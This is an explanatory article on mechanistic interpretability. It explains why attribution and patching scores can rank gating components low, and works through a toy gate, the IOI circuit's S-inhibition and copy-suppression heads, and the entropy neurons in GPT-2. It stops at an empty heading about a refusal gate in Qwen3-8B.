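# Low-salience bottlenecks: when importance scores miss the parts that control a neural network

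## What importance scores measure and how they can miss a gate

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. Large language models have billions of parts, too many to study one by one, so researchers usually begin by ranking components. A component is any part they can score or alter on its own, such as an attention head, a neuron or a single weight. They give each one an importance score, a number meant to measure how much it matters to some behaviour, and study those with the highest scores. Engineers who want a smaller or faster model use the same kind of ranking to choose low-scoring components to delete.

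Such a list can leave out parts that the behaviour depends on. Some components write almost nothing directly to the output and act by switching, directing or suppressing others. A low-salience bottleneck is a component, or a small group of them, that ranks low on the score in use even though the behaviour has to pass through it. The reasons for the low rank are mostly arithmetic, and a network with eleven parts is enough to show them.

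### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers wrote.

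Each layer has two sorts of component. Attention heads move information from one position to another. The output of a head at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV},$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The weights $a_{ij}$ come from the query-key part of the head, which compares position $i$ with each earlier position and passes the results through a softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. This part determines where the head looks. The matrix $W_{OV}$, the output-value part, determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, and this matters for what follows: an earlier component can redirect a head, by altering its queries or keys, without supplying any of the content that the head then copies.

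The other sort, the neuron, sits in MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which work on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a single number as a nonlinear function of the stream, and the block multiplies that number by a fixed vector and adds the result to the stream.

After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$. The result is one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a sum, so is the logit. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out component by component, which for a token $w$ comes to

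$$\text{logit}_w = \sum_c f^c(x)\, W_U[:,w].$$

Here $f^c(x)$ is what component $c$ adds to the stream at the last position, and the original token vector counts as one of the components. (A normalisation step rescales the stream first; the formula treats that scale as a constant.)

### A toy network with one gate

Suppose that ten components each write 1 to a logit, but only while an eleventh component is open. The ten are carriers: they write the signal that the output layer reads. The eleventh is a gate, a component whose state decides whether later components act. Its state is $g = \sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ depends on the input, and the gate also writes a little to the logit itself, $0.05\,g$. The whole network is then

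$$y = 10\,g + 0.05\,g = 10.05\,\sigma(z).$$

On the input of interest, $z = 8$, so $g$ is 0.9997 and the logit is 10.05. On a control input, $z = -8$, so the gate is shut and the logit is 0.003.

The sigmoid is a natural choice because it also appears in attention. If the other scores in an attention softmax stay constant, the weight on a token with score $s$ is $e^s/(e^s + C)$, where $C$ is the sum of the other scores' exponentials. This is a sigmoid in $s$, so an earlier component that moves a later head's attention onto or off a token is a gate of this shape.

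A score can miss this gate, or a slight variant of it, in four ways:

1. It counts only what a component writes directly to the output.
2. It extrapolates from a local slope, and the gate sits where the slope is almost zero.
3. It comes from removing one component at a time, while another component can do the same job.
4. It comes from unsuitable inputs, on which the gate never changes state or matters too seldom to move an average.

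### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest score takes a single term from the sum above. The direct logit attribution (DLA) of component $c$ is

$$\text{DLA}_c = f^c(x)\, W_U[:,w],$$

and it answers the question of how much of this logit the component wrote itself. One ordinary run of the model yields the figure for every component. Often researchers want to know why the model prefers one token to another, and then they subtract the same quantity for the rival token.

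In the toy network, the gate gets 0.05 out of 10.05, or 0.5%, and ranks last of the eleven components. Each carrier gets about 10%. The calculation is correct and exact, but the score by definition excludes effects that run through later components, and those make up nearly all of a gate's effect.

### Ablation and activation patching

To measure indirect effects, researchers intervene in a run. In an ablation they overwrite a component's activation $a$ with some other value $h$, let the rest of the network recompute, and record the change in the output:

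$$\Delta = y(x;\, a \leftarrow h) - y(x).$$

The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from one other input, and the choice strongly affects the result. Setting $g$ to zero reduces the toy model's logit to zero, while setting $z$ to zero only halves it, because $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If $z$ is near 8 on almost all of the data used for the average, replacing it with the average barely changes the logit, even though the entire output depends on the gate.

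Activation patching takes the replacement from a second run on a carefully chosen input. There is a "clean" input, on which the behaviour occurs, and a "corrupted" one, similar except for some key detail, on which it does not. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, insist that the two possible directions are different experiments. Noising corrupts one component of a clean run:

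$$\Delta_{\text{noise}} = y(x_{\text{clean}};\, a \leftarrow a(x_{\text{corrupt}})) - y(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

It tests necessity, that is, whether the behaviour weakens without the component's normal activation. Denoising restores one component of a corrupted run:

$$\Delta_{\text{denoise}} = y(x_{\text{corrupt}};\, a \leftarrow a(x_{\text{clean}})) - y(x_{\text{corrupt}}).$$

That tests sufficiency, whether this one activation is enough to bring the behaviour back.

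With the toy's control input as the corrupted input, noising the gate lowers the logit by 10.04, and noising one carrier lowers it by 1.00. Denoising raises it by the same amounts. The gate ranks last by DLA but first by patching effect, which is about ten times that of a carrier.

Real models can show this kind of mismatch too. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares direct attribution with patching in two reward models, networks that grade a language model's answers with a single number. For 64 attention and MLP blocks, Nadaf computed how much each block contributed directly to the grade and how far the grade moved under noising. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. In one example, the last MLP block had the largest direct contribution, 5.60 units, but a patching effect near zero, while the first MLP block had an unremarkable direct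 contribution and a patching effect of 30.31.

Each of these correlations rests on a single pair of answers, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Nadaf's comparison still supports the conclusion that a component's direct attribution shouldn't be used to infer its patching effect. It doesn't show that the first MLP block is a gate. Corrupting that block gives every later layer wrong input, and Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes the corresponding block of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, as working largely like an extension of the token vectors.

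Patching is exact for the inputs tested, but it requires a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Attribution patching

Nanda's answer to this cost is to replace the intervention by a straight-line estimate. Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

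$$\hat\Delta = \big(a(x_{\text{corrupt}}) - a(x_{\text{clean}})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\bigg|_{x_{\text{clean}}}.$$

It calculates how far the output would move if the slope at the starting point stayed the same throughout the change. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. Nanda estimates that this cuts the compute needed to patch every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL by a factor of about 30,000.

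In the toy network, $z$ changes by −16. The slope of the sigmoid at $z = 8$ is 0.000335, so the estimate is

$$-16 \times 10.05 \times 0.000335 = -0.054,$$

against a true effect of −10.04. It is too small by a factor of 186. (That it lands so near the 0.05 that the gate writes directly is an accident of the numbers; almost all of the 0.054 comes by way of the carriers.) The sigmoid is flat at $z = 8$, and the estimate contains no information about the drop further along. Starting from the control input does not help, since the curve is just as flat at −8. If $z$ went from 1 to −1 instead, the true effect would be −4.64 and the estimate −3.95, which is good enough for most purposes. So the trouble lies in saturation, the state in which an activation function hardly responds to its input, and a gate that is firmly open or firmly shut is saturated more or less by design.

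The logit is linear in what each carrier writes, so the estimates for the carriers are correct, at −1.00 each. A common procedure is to screen everything with attribution patching and then check the top of the list with real patching. Here, a shortlist of ten would consist of the ten carriers, and the check would confirm all of them. Nanda argues that in general false negatives are much worse than false positives in a screening tool, because the later check catches only the false positives.

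How often this happens depends on the component. In Nanda's trials on GPT-2 Small, the estimate was good for the outputs of attention heads and for most layers, but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block. Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives among the queries and keys of attention heads in the open model Pythia-12B. These often occurred when the patch changed an attention weight by a large amount, as one would expect from saturation.

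They also describe a failure that occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, if the direct effect is −10 and the indirect effect is +10.5, the true total is 0.5. If the gradient understates the indirect effect by only 5%, the estimated total is −0.025, which has the wrong sign and is a twentieth of the right size. More generally, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the leading term of the error is $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Several groups have used such analyses to build better estimates.

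### A second gate

Now let the toy have a second gate with its own $z_2$, again 8 on the clean input and −8 on the control, and its own direct contribution of 0.05. There are two natural ways to wire it. Either gate may suffice to open the carriers, or both may have to be open. The effects of altering the first gate alone are:

| Wiring | Noising | Denoising | Attribution patching, from the clean run |
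| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gate only | −10.04 | +10.04 | −0.05 |
| Two gates, either suffices | −0.05 | +10.04 | −0.0003 |
| Two gates, both needed | −10.04 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

When either gate is enough to keep the carriers working, corrupting one reduces the output by only the 0.05 that gate writes itself. Corrupting both removes the entire output. A researcher who removes components one at a time would therefore dismiss both gates as unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda treat this as an OR circuit and recommend denoising for it. Denoising fails on the AND circuit in the last row, because restoring one gate leaves the other shut.

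Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the difficulty to the counterfactual definition of cause that nearly all patching experiments rely on, in which an event is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. When two causes are each sufficient, neither meets this definition, because the other would still produce the effect. Mueller concludes that interpretability research systematically misses such causes. The toy example supports this, since running the noising test on more prompts of the same kind would not help.

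*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) works out the consequences for circuit discovery, the automated search for the subset of components that carries out a task. Noising can recover all the connections of an AND circuit but only some of those of an OR circuit, and denoising does the reverse. Most existing methods rely on noising. Those that delete connections one after another find part of an OR circuit, because deleting one of two interchangeable gates makes the other necessary. The order of deletion determines which one remains. Chen and colleagues argue that gradient estimates find none of the OR connections under noising, and the −0.0003 in the table is an example.

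The obvious remedy is to remove components in groups, but there are quickly too many groups to test. BERT, an older language model with 144 attention heads, has 10,296 pairs of heads and far more larger groups. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out a more basic problem in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. If removing A has one effect when B is present and another when B is absent, then importance is not a property of A alone. Self-repair, in which other components make up for one that a researcher has removed, further complicates measuring importance in real networks.

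### The choice of inputs

Patching detects a component only if its activation differs between the two inputs. Suppose the control input also opens the gate, so that $z$ is 8 in both runs. Noising, denoising and attribution patching then all return exactly zero for the gate, even though the full logit depends on it.

This is easy to do by accident, because good practice is to keep the two inputs as similar as possible. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of pairing a prompt about which country Angela Merkel leads with one about Joe Biden. Patching between them locates the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses the parts that establish that the question is about a political leader and that the answer should be a country, because those are in the same state for both prompts. One of those parts could well be a gate. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to try several corrupted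 prompts that break different things, which helps to the extent that researchers think of the right thing to break.

Averaging can also hide a gate, because scores are usually means over a dataset. If the gate decides the output on one input in 1,000 and has no effect on the rest, its mean effect is 10.04/1,000, or about 0.01. A component that adds 0.05 to the logit on every input scores five times as high. Nanda suspects that a great many circuits are rare and specialised like this, and mentions neurons in GPT-2 Small for the terms-and-conditions footer of the shopping site Etsy. Positive and negative effects can also cancel. A gate that raises the logit by 10 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 10 on the other half has a mean effect of zero, which is why Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging their estimates.

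A researcher who knows which inputs are the rare ones can average importance scores over those alone, and the gate again ranks at the top. Otherwise, they can take the maximum score over a large dataset, but this works only if the dataset contains at least one such input.

### Salience, bottlenecks and control points

Salience is how high a component ranks on a particular importance score, so the term means little unless we name the score. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), methods of circuit discovery differ mainly in how they quantify importance. Even with the same intervention, a different measure of the output can reverse a ranking. In the toy, for example, we can give the token one competitor with a logit of 0 and measure the token's probability instead of its logit. Corrupting one carrier then lowers the probability by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, because a logit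 of 9 gives nearly the same probability as a logit of 10. Corrupting the gate lowers it by 50 percentage points, so the gate ranks high on this score, while any carrier corrupted alone seems not to matter.

Importance can also be measured by a component's effect on an internal feature instead of on the output. Mueller re-examined a circuit in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, that continues numbered lists. The original circuit included a learned feature (a direction in the network's activations that researchers extract with a separate tool) for "next item in a sequence", but showed no inputs to it. Mueller then scored other features by their effect on that feature's activation and found a chain of earlier ones: detectors for single numbers, then for runs of numbers, then for increasing runs. These were missing from the original circuit because their effects on the final logits were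 too small. For a suspected gate, the analogous step is to pick one carrier and look for what controls it.

A bottleneck is a component or small group through which an input's influence on a behaviour must pass, regardless of how any score ranks it. In the original toy, the gate is a bottleneck because the difference between the two inputs reaches the logit only through $z$. The ten carriers together nearly form another, although no single carrier does. If there are two interchangeable gates, the pair is a bottleneck but neither gate is one by itself. Noising one gate and finding no change correctly shows that it is not a bottleneck by itself, but does not show that it plays no part. Mueller sees no general reason to expect bottlenecks at the scale of single neurons, heads or features, because the number of alternative paths grows so fast with depth. The entire residual stream after a layer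 is always a bottleneck, but identifying it explains little because it carries all the information that later layers use.

A bottleneck need not be a control point, which is a place where a small change in a network's state reliably changes its behaviour. At $z = 8$ the toy's gate is a bottleneck but a poor control point, because lowering $z$ from 8 to 7 moves the logit by only 0.006, and $z$ would have to fall to about 0 to halve the output. A change can also steer a network from a place that its normal computation does not use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching along a direction in a layer's activations can alter the output by activating components that are normally inactive on the task. An experimenter who flips the behaviour has therefore found a way to control it, but still has to show that the network normally uses that route.

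## Early cases in GPT-2: heads that redirect other heads and neurons that set confidence

Two of the best-documented cases of influential but inconspicuous components come from GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, few enough that researchers can test every head in turn. The first case is a group of heads that steers other heads, and the second is a handful of neurons that sets how confident the model is in its prediction.

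### The name-completion circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They built prompts of this form from 15 templates and subtracted the other name's logit from the right name's. Across 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. This comparison is lenient because a third word can still outscore both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on its own set of prompts.

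A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this procedure to a circuit of 26 heads. Its main stages, in the order in which they run, are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write into the stream that the name is a repeat, and where the earlier copy stands. Induction heads, which look for an earlier copy of the current token and attend to whatever followed it, supply much the same information.
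2. At the last token, S-inhibition heads (S for "subject", here John) fetch this information from the second "John" and write it into the stream there.
3. Name-mover heads, also at the last token, attend to one of the names and copy it into the prediction. Because of what the S-inhibition heads wrote, they attend mostly to "Mary".

### How path patching found the S-inhibition heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Ordinary activation patching wouldn't have told them which head acts on which, because a patched head affects everything after it. They therefore introduced path patching, which changes only what one head (the sender) passes to one chosen receiver. It works as follows:

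1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, and store all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the corrupted prompt and freeze every other head at its original output. Record the input that now arrives at the receiver. With the other heads frozen, the change can only have travelled along the residual stream and through MLP blocks.
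3. Run the original prompt once more, with the recorded input at the receiver and everything after it free to respond. The change in the logit difference measures the importance of that path.

The first receiver was the end of the residual stream, just before the logits, which makes this test close to direct logit attribution (DLA). Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero) caused a large drop. These heads are the name movers, and on average they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for many names through each head's output-value matrix and counted how often the same name came out among the top five tokens. This happened more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had a large effect in the opposite direction.

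A search that stopped here would have found the heads that write "Mary" but not the reason they write it instead of "John". The name movers copy whatever they attend to, so the reason had to lie in their queries or keys. It was unlikely to lie in the keys at "Mary", because "Mary" comes before the repeated "John" and information in GPT-2 flows only forwards. So Wang and colleagues took the name movers' queries as the next receiver. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 then caused a significant drop. When all four sent corrupted information to the queries, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John".

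These four S-inhibition heads are routers, components that decide where information is read from. To learn what they send, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Some alterations changed the identity of the repeated name, and others changed which of the two positions it occupied. The average logit differences were:

| Name indicated by the S-inhibition heads | Original position | Opposite position |
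| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The heads pass on a name's position more than its identity. Their signal is something like a pointer to a place in the sentence to avoid, whatever word is there. The most informative result is in the bottom right cell, where changing the outputs of four heads in layers 7 and 8 made the model prefer the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one, a swing of 6.7 logits. Activation patching on the group would therefore rank it very high, though the search for direct effects hadn't singled out any of the four. The heads do have some direct effect, but it's a minor part of what they do. After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues found S-inhibition heads among those that still pushed directly towards the right answer.

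If the model picks the right name by detecting that the other one is repeated, as this account holds, then repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases instead of 0.7%. An inserted sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%). They acknowledge that someone could have devised this test without knowing about the circuit.

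### What later work changed

The S-inhibition heads lower the logit of the subject, "John", mainly by stopping other heads from raising it. If they pushed it down themselves, they would have a large direct contribution, and DLA would find them immediately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a summary of the circuit in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the outcome correctly but gets the mechanism wrong, writing that these heads identify the subject and "actively suppress its logit at the final position".

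Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit is incomplete. With all other heads held at their average outputs, its 26 heads produce 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently, they found differences of up to 3.09 logits. These sets usually mixed several kinds of heads, and Wang and colleagues did not explain them. The differences remain even though the circuit includes eight backup name-mover heads, which take over when the regular name movers are removed.

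*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) made a more basic correction. Its method starts with one head's attention from one token to another. It splits the attention weight into contributions from earlier components, each along a particular direction in the stream, and removes the largest ones until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this backwards from the output gives a circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits clustered by which of the two names came first, and the heads received different signals in different clusters. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, was instead sensitive to small changes in wording. Wang and colleagues had averaged over both name orders, so their circuit is best seen as a blend of several mechanisms that share many parts.

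In the same experiments, Franco and colleagues removed some of the routing signals from the residual stream. This hardly changed the stream's direction (the cosine similarity before and after was close to 0.99), but it often changed performance on the task. However, their method selects signals for their effect on attention, so it can pick out signals that make no difference to the answer.

### Heads that lower the right answer

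Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the correct name, as the name movers do, but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they make the model's predictions less confident, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked at what 10.7 does on ordinary web text and found a more general job. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers tend to predict words that have already occurred, so "love" becomes a strong candidate for the next word. Head 10.7 responds to that prediction by attending back to the earlier "love", and then lowers the logit of "love". This leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call the process copy suppression, and they tested it in three ways:

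- *Examples.* They sampled from the 5% of completions on which the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. Copy suppression described 80% of the sample.
- *Weights.* They worked out from the weights what the head would do for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, attending to the token puts that same token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.72%, a prediction of the token makes the head attend to that token more strongly than to any other.
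- *A stripped-down head.* They replaced the head with a version that could only lower the logit of a token it attended to, and only if that token was among the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly.

The last test is the source of their headline figure. They measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With $D_{\text{strip}}$ for the stripped-down head and $D_{\text{abl}}$ for replacing the head's direct effect with its average, the share of the head's behaviour that copy suppression explains is

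$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{strip}}}{D_{\text{abl}}} = 76.9\%.$$

This is an unusually complete account of a single head, although it doesn't explain how strongly the head will act in a given context.

In the names task, once the name movers predict "Mary", a word that already occurs in the sentence, the negative heads suppress it as they do other copied words, though not enough to change the top prediction. So if nothing predicts "Mary", the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair after removal of the name movers to this reduction.

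Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging has some support. By one measure of calibration, the direct contribution of head 10.7 makes GPT-2 Small less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more so. McDougall and colleagues don't conclude that the head exists for this purpose. It might have formed to correct crude copying by earlier heads, or it might compensate for GPT-2's use of the same matrix to read tokens and to write predictions, which biases the model towards repeating the current token. The shared matrix can't fully explain the head, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use two separate matrices.

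### Would a ranking have kept either group?

If a researcher ranked all 144 heads by how much each adds directly to the right answer and kept only the top ones, the name movers would stay. The S-inhibition heads would be dropped because their direct contribution is small, and the negative heads because theirs has the wrong sign.

The second omission is easy to repair, because DLA does measure the negative heads, and sorting by absolute value puts them near the top. Negative scores can be informative. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles and used DLA on its middle layers. Many heads there attend to a particular row, column or box, lower the logits of the digits already in it and raise those of the missing digits. Keeping only the positive scores would hide the lowered logits, which are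 how the model applies the rule against repeats.

Taking absolute values doesn't help find the S-inhibition heads, because their direct contribution is small in magnitude. Finding them requires a method that includes indirect effects, such as activation patching, or a search for what controls the name movers.

Leaving out the negative heads can look harmless if a circuit is judged only by how closely it matches the full model on this task. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no negative or backup heads. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the complete circuit's was off by 0.46. But removing head 10.7, one of the negative heads, makes the model's predictions on general text worse. McDougall and colleagues warn that attribution methods which look only for components that help complete a task may ignore negative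 components and so give an unfaithful explanation. I think the importance of 10.7 depends on the behaviour being explained. A researcher can leave it out when explaining why the model answers "Mary", but probably not when explaining why it gives "Mary" a probability of only 49%.

### Neurons that write where the output layer doesn't read

The last layer of GPT-2 Small contains a few neurons with large output weights and almost no direct effect on the logits. Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov noticed them in 2023 and suspected that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. Wes Gurnee and colleagues independently found that these neurons change the entropy of the output, and named them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, so high entropy means low confidence.

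These neurons' large weights were puzzling because training penalises large weights, so they should survive only if they are useful, yet a neuron in the last layer has no later heads or neurons to act through. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that they act through the only remaining route, the normalisation step between the residual stream and the unembedding matrix.

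Entropy neurons work partly because of a property of the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the 768 numbers in the residual stream into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream that $W_U$ maps to nearly zero, so whatever a component writes there has little direct effect on the logits. They call these directions an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into it.

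The second fact is that the normalisation step, LayerNorm, divides the stream by its standard deviation, which depends on all directions, including the ignored ones. Let $x$ be the final stream with its mean already subtracted, and $d$ its number of dimensions, so that its standard deviation is $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. Split $x$ into $u + n$, where $n$ lies in the null space and $u$ is perpendicular to it. Since $nW_U \approx 0$, the logits are

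$$\frac{\sqrt d\,(u+n)\,W_U}{\sqrt{\|u\|^2+\|n\|^2}} \;\approx\; \frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{\|u\|^2+\|n\|^2}}\; u\,W_U.$$

The vector $n$ has disappeared from the top of the fraction but still enlarges the bottom. (I leave out a very small constant inside the square root and a learned bias that LayerNorm adds afterwards.) Compared with a stream in which $n = 0$, every logit shrinks by the same factor,

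$$s = \frac{\|u\|}{\sqrt{\|u\|^2+\|n\|^2}}.$$

The null-space part must be $\sqrt3$ (about 1.7) times as long as the rest of the stream to halve the logits, which is one reason for such a neuron to have large weights.

Take three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, with an entropy of 0.44 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0 gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the entropy rises to 0.83 nats. The order of the tokens is the same, and the model still predicts the first. Its training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, does change:

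| Correct token | Loss with logits 4, 2, 0 | Loss with logits 2, 1, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Second | 2.14 | 1.41 |
| Third | 4.14 | 2.41 |

Lowering the model's confidence increases its loss slightly when its top prediction is right and reduces it a lot when that prediction is wrong, so it helps in contexts where the top prediction is often wrong.

DLA can't detect any of this. The product of a null-space vector with $W_U$ is close to zero, and DLA assumes a fixed normalisation scale, which leaves out the whole mechanism.

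Attribution patching can do better if its gradient passes through the normalisation, but only when it starts with the neuron active. At $\|n\| = \sqrt3\,\|u\|$, removing $n$ raises $s$ from 0.5 to 1, and the linear estimate of the new value is 0.875. At $n = 0$, the slope is zero because a small perpendicular addition hardly lengthens a vector, so the estimated effect of switching the neuron on is also zero. Even a researcher who actually ablates the neuron can miss its effect by checking only whether the predicted token has changed.

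### How much of the effect runs through the normalisation

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by ablating a neuron in two ways. They first set it to its average activation, let the normalisation respond, and recorded the average absolute change in loss, which they called the total effect (TE). They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value, which gives the direct effect (DE). The share of the total effect that runs through the normalisation is $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$.

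On 25,600 tokens of web text, the direct and total effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total, in some cases only a small fraction of it. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The normalisation mechanism derived above accounted for roughly 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma.

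Differences in training may explain part of the variation. Dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, makes a network more likely to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout, and the one trained with it had a more pronounced null space.

They also studied neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, in a setting where limiting confidence should matter. They gave the model 100 tokens of text twice in a row. During the second copy, the model can use the first to predict each token, so its confidence rises sharply, and the neuron becomes more active. Holding the neuron at its average activity from the first copy reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%, so the model would be far more confident without the neuron's increase in activity. With shorter repeats that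 occur naturally in web text, the reduction was up to 20%.

The neuron responds to induction heads, which make this kind of copying possible. Forcing the most important of them, head 5.1, to attend only to the start of the text lowered the neuron's activation from about 9 to about 4. But Stolfo and colleagues found that the induction heads' direct contribution to the input of the entropy neurons was unremarkable for five of the six, and often had the opposite sign to the total effect. Later heads and MLP blocks apparently reverse the signal before it reaches the neurons. Direct attribution, applied here to a neuron instead of a logit, would have suggested that the induction heads suppress the neuron.

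### Later tests of the entropy neurons

The strongest confirmation that entropy neurons work by changing LayerNorm's divisor came from a project with another aim. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant, one normalisation layer at a time, and retrained the model briefly after each step. This should disable any neuron that works by changing the divisor. Setting any of the three strongest entropy neurons to its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the modified model. The effect was smaller but still present in a control model with normal LayerNorm and the same amount of retraining, so retraining alone weakens these neurons somewhat but doesn't disable them.

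The modified model was also more confident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Baroni and colleagues think the increase in overconfidence is too large to be caused only by losing the entropy neurons.

For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, they also compared DLA with the exact direct effect, which they obtained by subtracting a head's output and normalising again. The average error was 49% of the average size of the effect, and in the model with constant divisors it was zero. Assuming a fixed scale therefore distorts the scores of many more components than a few unusual neurons. The models without LayerNorm had a loss only 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the originals on their main comparison, so GPT-2 can evidently learn to predict text almost as well without entropy neurons. These neurons have low salience under DLA, but I don't think they count as a bottleneck, because other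 components, such as head 10.7, also influence confidence, and the choice of token mostly doesn't depend on entropy neurons.

Entropy neurons sometimes change a model's answer as well as its confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that contradict common knowledge, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer followed the prompt (Italy), the model's own knowledge (France) or neither. They then set the entropy neurons to their average activation. In Phi-1.5, where they had identified 12 such neurons, 2.5% of the "neither" answers switched to following the prompt, compared with 0.3% when they did the same to random neurons. The entropy neuron figure for Llama-3-8B was 6.2%.

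Since the models always output their top-ranked token, a pure change of scale could not have produced these switches. The switches presumably come from the part of the neurons' output outside the null space, or from the learned bias that I left out of the derivation. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context in favour of stored knowledge, but the evidence that they favour stored knowledge is thin. Among Phi-1.5 answers that had relied on stored knowledge, only 0.4% switched to the prompt, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

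Their search also revealed a problem with how researchers find these neurons. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write into the null space have smaller weights than the other neurons in their layer. Large weights first drew attention to entropy neurons in GPT-2, and some later work still uses them as a filter. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), for example, considers only the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights. It finds largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and infers that they can't explain why the two versions differ in confidence. In a model like Llama-3-8B, this filter could discard the relevant neurons. Even where it keeps them, the paper compares their weights, and two models can share a neuron with identical output weights but activate it to very different degrees.

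## A refusal gate in Qwen3-8B that output attribution ranks low

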